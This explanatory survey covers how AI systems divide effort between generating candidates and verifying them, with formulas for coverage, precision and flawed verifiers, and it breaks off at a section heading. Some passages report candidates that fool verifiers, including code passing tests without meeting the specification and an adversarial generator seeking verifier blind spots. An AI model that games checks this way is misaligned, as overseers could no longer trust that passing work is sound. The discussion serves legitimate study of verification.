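# Dividing search effort between generating candidates and verifying them in AI systems

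## How a system searches by generating and checking

A language model writes text one small piece (a token) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution. If it is given the same problem ten times, it will usually produce ten different attempts, some right and some wrong. Many AI systems use this variation by collecting several attempts, checking them, and returning only one. Engineers use the method for mathematics, programming, and agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running commands and reading the results.

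A system that searches by generating and checking has five parts. The generator is the model that produces N answers, called candidates (researchers who train the generator often call it the policy). A verifier, which may be a program, another model or a person, judges the candidates. A selection rule uses those judgements to choose which answer to submit. The budget, measured in computing operations, money or time, limits how many candidates the system can produce and how closely it can check them.

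*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which all five are easy to see. It was tested on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long command-line tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 makes five attempts at each task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper Google model, then compares attempts in pairs and scores both, and the system submits the attempt with the best record. Each comparison averages 24 rounds of scoring, eight on each of three criteria. One criterion is whether the attempt meets every requirement of the task. A single attempt by GPT-5.5 succeeds 83.1% of the time, and at least one of the five attempts succeeds on 92.1% of tasks. The submitted attempt succeeds 86.5% of the time, so checking gained 3.4 of a possible 9 percentage points.

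### Coverage, error rates and precision

The 92.1% is the system's coverage, the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all N fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so coverage is $1-(1-p)^N$. With $p = 0.2$ and ten attempts, all ten fail with probability $0.8^{10}$, about 0.11, so coverage is 89%. To benefit from that coverage, the system needs a way to pick out a correct candidate, because choosing one at random succeeds only 20% of the time, the same as making a single attempt.

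Actual coverage is lower than this formula predicts, because some problems are much harder than others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The model solves an average problem 27% of the time, so the formula gives 96% coverage at ten attempts, but the measured coverage is 61%. The model almost never succeeds on 44 of the 128 problems, and ten attempts at those are barely better than one.

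Two rates describe a verifier that accepts or rejects candidates. The true-positive rate is the share of correct candidates it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong candidates it accepts. Iyengar measured both for language models acting as judges. On a set of MATH problems, a judge picked at random from a pool of eight accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones.

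The user of the system cares about a different number, precision, which is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Precision depends on the generator as well as the verifier. Suppose a judge with those error rates faced 100 candidates from the generator that succeeds one time in five. It would accept about 19 of the 20 correct candidates and about 41 of the 80 wrong ones, and a little under a third of what it accepted would be right. (The general formula for success with a flawed verifier starts from this count.)

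### Kinds of verifier

The most reliable verifier is a proof checker such as Lean, a language in which people or models write mathematical proofs for a computer to check step by step. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) classes proof checkers as oracles because they have no false positives, meaning that any proof they accept is correct. A checker may fail to accept a good proof, for instance by running out of time, but then the generator can try again, and checking takes only machine time. But as Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Lean cannot process every mathematical proof, and most of what people ask of a language model is not a proof.

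A test suite runs a candidate program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. This is automatic and takes little compute, but it checks only the program's outputs, and only on the inputs that somebody thought to include. It can accept incorrect programs and reject correct ones. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software, had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same candidate. In CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, 35 of the 122 problems they examined had known correct solutions that failed the tests.

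Code can also pass the tests without being good. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Research Update* (2025) that an agent running the early-2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of software issues. METR staff read 15 of the agent's changes by hand and found none that a project could merge as it stood.

When no program can check a candidate, a model has to do it, such as a reward model, which is a network trained to give candidates a numerical score. It reads each candidate only once, so a check takes little compute. The quality of its training examples limits how reliable the score is, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues list a bias toward long answers among those that reward models learn.

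A generative verifier is a language model that writes out a check of the candidate and then gives a verdict. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) note in *When To Solve, When To Verify* that this lets the system average the verdicts from several independent checks of one candidate. The checks are long, though. Singhi and colleagues allowed their trained verifiers twice as many tokens for a check as for a solution, so a single check could use more compute than generating a new candidate, which is why their compute formula counts both. An engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that language models also tend to grade language-model output generously, even when a separate agent did the work. The engineer still found it far easier to tune the separate judge to be sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

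Human readers are the most expensive checkers, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues add that human judgements are noisy and hard to obtain in quantity. But METR's reviewers saw faults that the tests had missed. Checking gets more expensive from proof checker to human reader, but that order only very roughly matches falling reliability.

### Selection rules

The simplest rule is majority voting, also known as self-consistency, which needs no verifier. The system submits the most common final answer among the candidates. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) argues that sound lines of reasoning are more likely than faulty ones to reach the same answer. In the example with ten attempts and $p = 0.2$, two answers are typically correct. Voting selects the correct answer if the eight wrong ones all differ, but not if three of them match because of a common mistake.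 Voting also requires answers short enough to match exactly, such as numbers, so it is of little use for programs or essays, where two good answers are rarely identical.

Under an accept-or-reject rule, the verifier checks each candidate separately against a standard. The system can stop at the first candidate that passes and leave the rest of its compute budget unused, and if none passes, it can decline to answer. This is the natural rule for proof checkers and test suites.

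Best-of-N means drawing N candidates and submitting the one with the highest verifier score. The verifier only has to pick out the best candidate, not judge whether any is good enough, and the system always submits something. If the verifier overrates one bad candidate enough to put it above every good one, the system submits the bad one. Coarse scores can also produce ties. When Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash give whole-number scores, about 27% of comparisons were tied. They removed the ties by averaging all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, instead of taking only the most likely score.

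### Trained verifiers for school mathematics

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI combined these parts to solve grade-school arithmetic problems. They assembled GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that each take two to eight steps. GPT-3 models did poorly on them because one early mistake usually ruined the rest of the solution. The team extrapolated that, with ordinary training on the dataset, a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, whereas the largest GPT-3 had 175 billion.

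The researchers trained a generator on the 7,500 training problems for only two passes through the data, because with more passes its single best guess kept improving but its hundred guesses became too similar and coverage fell. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. This produced about 750,000 labelled examples without anyone having to read the reasoning, but it also labelled as correct some solutions that had reached the right number by bad reasoning. The researchers used these examples to train a second model, the verifier, to predict the probability that a solution was correct. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to a new problem and the system submitted the one the verifier scored highest.

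A generator and a verifier with 6 billion parameters each did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model answering once. Cobbe and colleagues described the gain as equivalent to a thirtyfold increase in model size. That comparison leaves out the computation used for the search. By a rough count of parameters, writing and scoring 100 solutions with the small models takes seven times as much computation as producing one answer with the large model.

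In side experiments, "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" (Cobbe et al., 2021) found that a large generator with a small verifier outperformed a small generator with a large verifier. The paper suggests that the verifier may have relied more on coarse cues than on real checking. Accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to about 400 and then began to fall, which the paper attributes to the search finding wrong solutions that fooled the verifier.

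### Coverage outruns selection

Three years later Brown and colleagues raised the number of candidates to 10,000 per problem. On the 128 MATH problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 candidates to 98.44% with 10,000. They tried three ways of choosing the final answer: majority voting, best-of-N with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%. Iyengar, using the same released samples, puts majority voting near 43%, with similarly little change as candidates were added.

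Voting can't select a correct answer that turns up only once in a thousand attempts, even though that answer adds to coverage. A good enough verifier could, and there seems to have been sound reasoning for it to detect. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct answers to GSM8K problems and found that the reasoning was sound in over 90% of them, but the reward model failed to detect that reasoning.

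The 98% may include problems the model did not really solve. In *Keep Guessing?* (2024), Yona, Honovich and colleagues guessed the 1,000 most common answers in the training set for each of the same 128 problems, without using the questions, and covered 73% of them. The larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct covered 97% with 1,000 real attempts, and 91% with ten real attempts followed by 990 such guesses. They also read ten solutions by a much weaker model, Pythia-12B, that ended in the right answer, and found incorrect reasoning in nine. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a Microsoft report, attributes such cases to benchmarks that compare only final answers.

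Some of the "correct" candidates that selection missed were therefore lucky guesses, which a good verifier should reject. Excluding them narrows the gap but doesn't close it. With ten attempts, where guessing can help much less, Llama-3-8B-Instruct already covers 61% of the problems, well above the level where voting stops improving.

Brown and colleagues' results look far better on tasks with an automatic verifier. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. But the same tests both selected the winning candidate and graded it, and a programmer with a new bug report does not have those tests.

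*CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses among candidate fixes using tests the model writes itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten candidate fixes for each of 500 issues, and a test script for each fix. At least one candidate was correct for 69.8% of the issues, and picking a candidate at random would have solved 45.8%. The best selection method ran the model-written tests on the candidates, kept the three that passed the most, and had the model write further tests to choose among them. It solved 57.4%, about half of the possible gain over random selection. The run cost around $2,300. The final selection accounted for only 5.8% of that, though writing the test scripts, which helped the generator as well as the verifier, accounted for another 19.2%.

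Better verifiers have since narrowed the gap between coverage and the success rate of submitted answers, but unevenly. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call this the "generation-verification gap" in their title, a phrase also used for how much better a model is at judging answers than at producing them. They combined 33 reward models and language-model judges, giving more weight to those they estimated to be more accurate, and improved on the first attempts of 70-billion-parameter models by 14.5% on average. Iyengar found that this combined score picks a right answer on 86–93% of a set of MATH problems, but on only about 43% of GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where a single call to one judge does better. Kwok and colleagues' 2026 system recovered a quarter of the available gain on the 500 issues that Ehrlich and colleagues had used, with three candidates from three different models.

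Cobbe and colleagues justified their method partly by arguing that verification is "a simpler task than generation in general". How much a system can gain from checking depends on whether, and for which tasks, this is true of language models. The drop in accuracy beyond 400 candidates raises the separate question of what happens to the submitted answer as a system relies more heavily on a verifier that makes mistakes to select among candidates. Each check also costs money that could have been spent on generating another candidate, so anyone who builds such a system has to decide how to split a fixed budget between the two.

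## What theory says about whether checking is easier than solving

When Cobbe and colleagues called verification a simpler task than generation, they could have meant any of three things. The first is that checking an answer takes fewer computing steps than finding one, which depends only on the problem. The second is that a model needs less training data to learn to check than to learn to solve. The third is that a particular trained model judges answers more accurately than it produces them, which only tests of that model can establish.

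Checking can be easier than solving in one sense without being easier in another. A language model may make a mistake even in a check that needs only ten steps. A model may also check well and solve badly only because its developers trained it to check and not to solve. People who argue that checking is easier often start from complexity theory, which covers only the number of computing steps.

### P versus NP and certificates

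A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the edges that visits every vertex exactly once and returns to its start. To check a proposed cycle through 20 vertices, a program confirms that every vertex appears once and that an edge joins each vertex to the next, which takes a few dozen look-ups. To find a cycle, the program could try every order, but 20 vertices have about $6 \times 10^{16}$ different circular orders. Better algorithms need far fewer steps, but the worst-case work of every known algorithm still grows exponentially with the number of vertices, while the work of checking grows roughly in proportion to it.

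Computer scientists describe this difference with two classes of yes-or-no questions. P contains the questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate, a piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Does this graph have a Hamiltonian cycle?" is in NP because the cycle itself is the certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means that some questions in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm. If they are right, the Hamiltonian cycle question is one of these, because a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every question in NP.

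Factoring is another example. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone else to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

P ≠ NP gives only limited support to the general claim that checking is easier than solving. It concerns the hardest cases of a problem as the cases grow, so small cases can still be easy to solve. A laptop, for example, finds a Hamiltonian cycle in a ten-vertex graph at once. NP also guarantees quick checks only for "yes" answers. A Hamiltonian cycle is itself proof that a graph has one, but nobody knows a short certificate that works for every graph without one. Claims that something has no faults tend to be hard to check in the same way, since one input that crashes a program proves that it has a bug,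 but no single input proves that it has none. The biggest limit is that NP contains only problems whose solutions come with a certificate that an algorithm can check quickly, so P ≠ NP gives no reason to expect quick checks for other problems.

### Wentworth's halting example

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, builds on this limit in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Wentworth reads P ≠ NP as claiming only that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check. The post then gives a problem that is harder to check than to solve, which is to write a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. Solving it is trivial, since a program that prints one word and stops will do. But no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts.

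The standard proof is by contradiction. If a perfect verifier existed, someone could write a program that runs the verifier on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the verdict, looping forever if the verdict is "halts" and stopping if it is "loops". The verifier would be wrong about that program.

A commenter gives a less exotic example, which reverses Cook's. A solver asked for a number that is the product of exactly two primes can multiply two large primes and return the result. A verifier who receives only that number has no known quick way to check it, short of factoring it. If the solver also supplies the two primes, the check is quick. Which task is easier can therefore depend on whether the solver supplies a certificate, in this case the two primes.

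The first reply to Wentworth accepts that such cases exist but questions their relevance. Someone who asks for a program that halts doesn't have to judge every possible program. If they receive one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops only if it finds one, they can reject it and ask for another. The commenter compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches is hard to judge, but the builder can easily make it twelve. Another commenter suggests that a crude rule would be enough for halting, such as accepting only programs with no loops or recursive calls (functions that call themselves). This rule never accepts a program that runs forever. It accepts only a small share of the programs that halt, but a generator can easily write one that passes.

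A reply in the thread turns from borderline cases to adversarial ones. The verifier has to be right about every candidate it receives, and a generator trying to get bad work accepted will look for cases that fool the verifier rather than ones that leave it unsure. Asking for another attempt helps only if the verifier notices that it is unsure. The halting proof is an example, because it uses a program designed around the verifier.

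The commenters test these positions on software security. The rejoinder is that writing secure software is easier than verifying that it is secure. The reply is that a correct claim to have found a vulnerability is easy to verify, if necessary by carrying out the attack, so a verifier could rely on other systems to search for faults. A third commenter objects that finding and fixing faults one at a time never establishes that none are left. This is the same one-sidedness as in NP, because a fault has a certificate but the absence of faults usually doesn't.

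Wentworth's example refutes the claim that checking is always easier, but it also changes the task, as another commenter points out. In the Hamiltonian cycle problem the solver is given a graph, whereas in the halting problem the solver chooses the program and can pick the easiest one. A programmer who has to write something useful has less freedom. Most useful programs need loops, so the crude rule would reject nearly all of them.

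The reply works only if the verifier can recognise some of the good candidates, since otherwise it rejects everything, and can detect when its own judgement is unreliable. An accept-or-reject rule can use the reply's remedy, but best-of-N can't, because it always returns an answer. With enough candidates, best-of-N selects the ones that fool the verifier even without an adversary, as it may have done in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment.

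Good candidates are harder to recognise when nobody can state what "good" means. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth argues that most real-world problems are outside NP, and gives the example of shopping for a refrigerator. The buyer can't easily write down a test for which one is best by their own long-term values. This isn't strictly a complexity result, because a problem belongs to no complexity class until somebody defines a correct answer, but the buyer still has no certificate showing that a given refrigerator is the best choice. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher named in the title, is more optimistic about checking, and the disagreement bears on how much work people can delegate to AI.

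### Learning to check without learning to solve

Complexity theory assumes that somebody has already written the checking algorithm. A language model has to learn to check from examples, and it might need to learn to solve along the way. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that it need not. Their theorem is about a kind of reward model in which one network does both jobs. The score of an answer $y$ to a problem $x$ is

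$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the original model writes that answer, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability after training, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. An answer scores well if training has made the model more likely to write it. These "implicit" reward models often judge less accurately than ordinary ones, and one suggested explanation was that they have the harder job of learning to generate correct answers as well.

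Razin and colleagues' theorem undercuts that explanation. They call a model a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it scores every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every wrong one. They show that a model can do this while its total probability of writing a correct answer rises by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

The proof constructs such a model by multiplying the original probabilities of the correct answers by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leaving those of the wrong answers unchanged, and then dividing all of them by a constant $Z$ so that they add up to one. Each correct answer now scores $\delta-\beta\ln Z$ and each wrong answer scores $-\beta\ln Z$, so the difference is exactly $\delta$. Because $Z$ is greater than 1, the probability of a correct answer grows by less than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If that factor is 10 and the original model solves a problem once in a trillion attempts,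 the new model separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly but solves the problem only about once in a hundred billion attempts.

This proves that such a model exists, but it doesn't show whether training would find it or how many examples training would need. The factor can also be enormous. Razin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 in their main experiments, and at that value a margin of 1 allows a factor of $e^{100}$, about $10^{43}$, which is enough to turn a very bad generator into an excellent one. So the theorem alone doesn't establish whether a real model that learns to check will stay bad at solving.

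Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on 1,000 random graphs with ten vertices each. Every graph came with one ordering of the vertices that was a Hamiltonian cycle and one that wasn't. On 200 new graphs, the implicit reward model scored the true cycle higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model. The implicit reward model then generated one answer for each graph in the training and test sets, and none of the answers was a Hamiltonian cycle.

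Performance on the two skills clearly differed, though the checking test may have been easy. In graphs made by the paper's recipe, a random ordering would lack about six of the ten edges it needs, and a model could detect that without checking every step. The experiment also doesn't show which skill takes less data to learn, because the researchers didn't train a model specifically to find cycles.

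A model can also learn a narrower kind of checking than its developers intended. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained implicit and ordinary reward models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement, such as "A truthful reply is yes". When they reworded the answers without changing the meaning, the implicit models became extremely inaccurate. The ordinary models, which score the network's internal representation of the whole answer, made no mistakes.

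Measured by the length of the shortest program, solving can be simpler than checking and is never much more complex. Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability* that any verifier becomes a generator if you add a search routine that tries answers until one passes, although the search may take impossibly long. The reverse doesn't work in general, because a generator may produce only one of many correct answers and so can't be used to tell whether a different one is also right. Kim nevertheless expects verifiers to cope better than generators with new problems.

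### What a verifier adds as data and compute grow

In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) compare two ways of teaching a model to use a long token budget, and they count the training examples each one uses. A "verifier-free" method trains the model to imitate $n$ correct solutions from an expert. A "verifier-based" method uses no expert solutions. The model writes $n$ attempts of its own, and an annotator scores them. The method trains a verifier on those scores, then trains the model to write solutions that the verifier scores highly.

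The measure of success rewards speed as well as correctness. The model can use up to $H$ tokens on a problem. It scores nothing until it reaches the correct solution, and then gets one point for every remaining token. If $H$ is 1,000 and the model reaches the solution at token 300, it scores about 700 points.

Under the paper's assumptions, the imitator can fall short of its expert by an amount of order $H/\sqrt{n}$, while the verifier-based method falls short of the best expert by at most order $H/n$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, these amounts are 100 points and 1 point when $H$ and $n$ are both 10,000, and 1,000 points and 1 point when both are a million. The gap grows as $\sqrt{H}$ when the amount of data, $n$, grows in proportion to the token budget, $H$.

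A model trained to imitate correct solutions does badly because those solutions differ so much. Some go straight to the answer, and others go through several failed attempts first. The data doesn't mark the direct solutions as better, so the model has to learn the whole mixture. A verifier-based method can use scores to learn which attempts are worth repeating.

The proof rests on these assumptions:

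- The base model's solutions to a problem vary widely in how many tokens they need, and this variation grows in proportion to $H$.
- On every problem, the base model has at least some fixed probability, $c_0$, of beating its own average score by a set margin. The paper calls this anti-concentration.
- The expert's behaviour is not too far from the base model's.
- The amount of data grows at least as fast as the token budget.
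- The annotator's scores are correct, and the test problems come from the same source as the training problems.

The result for imitators is also a worst case. Every imitation method does this badly on some combination of expert and scoring, but it may do better on others.

Anti-concentration is demanding because it requires the base model to succeed sometimes on every problem. On MATH, Setlur and colleagues found that about a quarter of the base model's correct solutions cleared the margin, which makes $c_0$ roughly a quarter of the success rate. The bound on the verifier-based method's shortfall contains the factor $1/c_0$, which is about 400 for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time. The guarantee is practically useless on problems like the 44 that Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never solved in Iyengar's data.

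Setlur and colleagues also compared the two approaches in practice, using Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. One approach trained models to imitate records of search, in which several wrong attempts led up to a correct one. The other was best-of-N with a trained verifier. Best-of-N used test-time tokens about eight times more efficiently, and the gap widened as data and tokens grew together. But imitation was 2.1 percentage points more accurate on the problems where the base model's solutions varied least, though it was 2.6 points less accurate on those with medium variation and 4.7 points less accurate on those with high variation. They suggest that best-of-N did worse on the low-variation problems because its verifier made mistakes or because no candidate was correct.

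Setlur and colleagues' theorem is about the value of correctness scores to somebody who can get them. It doesn't prove that checking is easier to learn than solving, and they explicitly don't assume that it is. The theorem counts one score and one expert solution as equal amounts of data, regardless of the effort needed to get each. Scoring an answer to a mathematics problem takes almost no effort if the correct answer is known. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, lists cases where scoring would take a lot of effort, such as judging whether an academic paper is any good or whether a human-written proof is sound.

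### What makes a task easy to check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task suitable for training by verification: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's real quality, and the check can rank solutions by quality instead of only passing or failing them.

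Wei supports the law by noting that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Wei also notes, a benchmark that is hard to verify would be unlikely to become popular. Most solved benchmarks would therefore be easy to verify even if the law were false. Factoring large numbers shows why the ability to rank solutions matters. It has the other four properties, but a wrong pair of factors gives no useful hint of how to find the right one. By contrast, one of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. Valid arrangements can be ranked by size, so a search can improve on them little by little.

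Whether checking is easier than solving depends on the task. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Wei also counts building a website like Instagram as easier to check than to do, since any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. A layperson can't tell whether it is secure, though. Other tasks take about the same effort to check as to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it. Some claims are much harder to check than to make. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

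Preparation can move a task from one of these groups to another. Checking the final answer to a competition mathematics problem is trivial with an answer key, but Kim argues that without one it is almost as hard as solving the problem, because the answer alone gives the verifier so little to work with. A test suite similarly makes code easier to check, because running the tests is faster than reading the code. In other cases preparation helps only partly. Wei gives the example of a request to name a Dutch football player, where a list of famous players would speed up many checks but wouldn't include everyone.

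Writing an answer key means solving the problem, so it makes sense when many candidates or training runs will use the same key, but it doesn't help a user with a new problem. For a new problem, a system can produce supporting material along with the answer. Kim mentions written-out reasoning, a critique by another model, and tests that a model writes from the instructions. The problem and the answer already determine whether the answer is correct, so this material adds no information about correctness, but it can greatly reduce the computation the verifier needs. Cunningham recommends asking the model for a Lean proof, a set of unit tests, or a checklist that an independent model then goes through.

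These aids vary in strength. A Lean proof is a full certificate, provided that the formal statement matches what the user meant. Tests answer a narrower question than the user's. Cunningham classes whether code passes a specific test as easy to verify, and whether it fulfils a specification as hard. METR's reviewers found that code can pass its tests without fulfilling its specification.

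## The mathematics of selecting with a verifier that makes mistakes

Most verifiers accept some wrong candidates. The resulting loss depends on how often the verifier errs, how often the generator is right, and how many candidates the system draws. A short formula gives the exact relationship for one simple selection rule.

### The success formula

A generator solves a given problem with probability $p$ on each attempt. The verifier's true-positive rate is $t$ and its false-positive rate is $f$. The system draws $N$ candidates, discards those the verifier rejects, and submits one of the rest at random. If the verifier rejects all of them, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure.

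Iyengar derives the probability of success from two quantities. A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability $a = tp$. It is wrong and accepted with probability $f(1-p)$, so the verifier accepts it, rightly or wrongly, with probability

$$s = a + f(1-p).$$

All $N$ candidates fail the check with probability $(1-s)^N$, so the system has something to submit with probability $1-(1-s)^N$. An accepted candidate is correct with probability $a/s$, which is the verifier's precision on this problem. The random choice among accepted candidates takes no account of which are correct, so the submitted one is also correct with probability $a/s$, however many there were to choose from. Multiplying the two gives

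$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

With a perfect verifier ($t=1$, $f=0$), this becomes the coverage formula $1-(1-p)^N$. With any other verifier, success can't exceed $a/s$, because the part in brackets is at most 1. Extra candidates raise the chance that the verifier accepts something, but not the chance that an accepted candidate is right.

A system that stops at the first accepted candidate has the same chance of success and needs fewer draws. With no cap on attempts, it needs $1/s$ draws on average. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) also shows this.

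### Why hard problems suffer most

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones. The table compares a problem that the generator solves 20% of the time with one that it solves 1% of the time.

| Candidates | Coverage, $p=0.2$ | Success, $p=0.2$ | Coverage, $p=0.01$ | Success, $p=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 89% | 75% | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | over 99% | 82% | 63% | 15% |
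| 1,000 | over 99% | 82% | over 99% | 15% |

On the easier problem, $a = 0.18$ and $s = 0.22$, so the ceiling is 82%, and ten candidates are enough to reach 75%. On the harder one, $a = 0.009$ and $s = 0.0585$, so the ceiling is 15%. A thousand candidates will almost certainly include a correct one, but the verifier will accept about 50 wrong candidates along with about nine correct ones.

The reason is clearer in odds. The odds that an accepted candidate is correct are

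$$\frac{t}{f}\times\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Acceptance by this verifier multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by $0.9/0.05 = 18$. Odds of 1 to 4 become 4.5 to 1, so 82% of accepted candidates are correct. On the hard problem, odds of 1 to 99 become only 18 to 99, or 15%. Accepting every correct candidate would raise that share only to 17%. To reach 82%, the verifier's false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.2%.

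False positives reduce success only slightly when $N$ is small. On the easier problem, they lower it from 32.8% to 32.0% with two candidates and from 86% to 75% with ten. A trial with few candidates can therefore make a flawed verifier look almost perfect.

A benchmark mixes easy and hard problems, so its overall ceiling is the average of the formula's results for each problem. If half the problems have $p=0.2$ and half have $p=0.01$, the overall ceiling is 49%. Applying the formula to the average success rate of 10.5% would instead give 68%.

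Stroebl and colleagues had already pointed out in 2024 that precision limits the accuracy of resampling at any budget. They concluded that a weak model can't catch up with a stronger one through more attempts if the stronger model's single attempt is correct more often than the weak model's accepted answers are. On the hard problem above, a model that is right one time in five beats the weaker one at any budget.

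They also asked what happens when a wrong answer does harm. They took 200 programs per problem from several models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The original tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests determined which programs were correct. A correct program earned one point, a wrong program that passed the original tests lost points, and the score was zero if no program passed. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though extra attempts carried no penalty.

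This happens even though each attempt is as good as the last, because the easy problems get their answers within a few attempts and later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. The half-and-half mixture above behaves the same way. With a penalty of one point, each draw that affects the result raises the score on average for the easier problem and lowers it for the harder one, and the total is highest at seven candidates per problem.

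### Moving the threshold

Many verifiers give each candidate a score, and the system's builder chooses the threshold for acceptance. Raising the threshold lowers both $t$ and $f$. Plotting $t$ against $f$ for every threshold gives the verifier's ROC curve, which runs from the origin, where the verifier accepts nothing, to the top right, where it accepts everything.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that for a single problem this curve and $p$ together determine the accuracy of both accept-or-reject sampling and best-of-N. Nothing else about the verifier matters. As the threshold rises, $t/f$ approaches the slope $m$ of the curve at the origin, and accuracy approaches

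$$\frac{mp}{mp+(1-p)}.$$

This is the precision ceiling with $m$ in place of $t/f$. If some threshold excludes every wrong candidate and still admits some correct ones, the limit is 100%. Best-of-N has the same limit, because with enough candidates the winner comes from the top of the score range. A verifier that is good on average but whose highest scores are unreliable is therefore a poor choice for a large search.

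The two rules differ at ordinary budgets. If the curve is concave, meaning that a higher score is always at least as good a sign of correctness as a lower one, accept-or-reject sampling does at least as well as best-of-N for the same average number of candidates. This is because it can stop once it accepts a candidate and generate more for the problems where it hasn't accepted one. Best-of-N is still easier to run, since the number of candidates is fixed in advance and they can all be generated at once. In tests on GSM8K and MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, Dorner and colleagues found that accept-or-reject sampling did better at small budgets and best-of-N did about as well at larger ones.

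They also prove that results at small budgets don't predict results at large ones. A small budget requires a lenient threshold, where performance depends on the top right of the ROC curve. A larger budget allows a stricter threshold, where performance depends on the part near the origin. Little can be inferred about the shape of one end from the other. On GSM8K, verifiers built from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B gave the same accuracy at low budgets, and a gap appeared only as the budget grew.

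The ceiling may also apply to training. Developers often use reinforcement learning to make a model more likely to write answers that a verifier rewards, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Dorner and colleagues show that if the reward is a fixed accept-or-reject verdict, the ideal trained model's distribution of answers approaches that of accept-or-reject sampling from the original model as the penalty shrinks to zero. Its accuracy therefore approaches the verifier's precision on the original model's answers.

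Mukherjee and colleagues add a limit on how far selection may move the answers away from what the generator would normally write. With a tight limit, even a perfect verifier can't improve much on the generator, so a flawed one loses little by comparison. As the limit loosens, the loss at first grows. It then grows or shrinks depending on the verifier's error rates, and finally levels off at

$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{p\,(t-f)}{s}\right),$$

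which simplifies to $1-a/s$. The quantity $t-f$, known as Youden's index, is a common summary of a verifier's quality, but it isn't enough by itself to fix the ceiling. A verifier with $t=0.85$ and $f=0$ has the same index as the one in the table, 0.85, and its ceiling is 100% on both problems.

### Best-of-N as a contest between extremes

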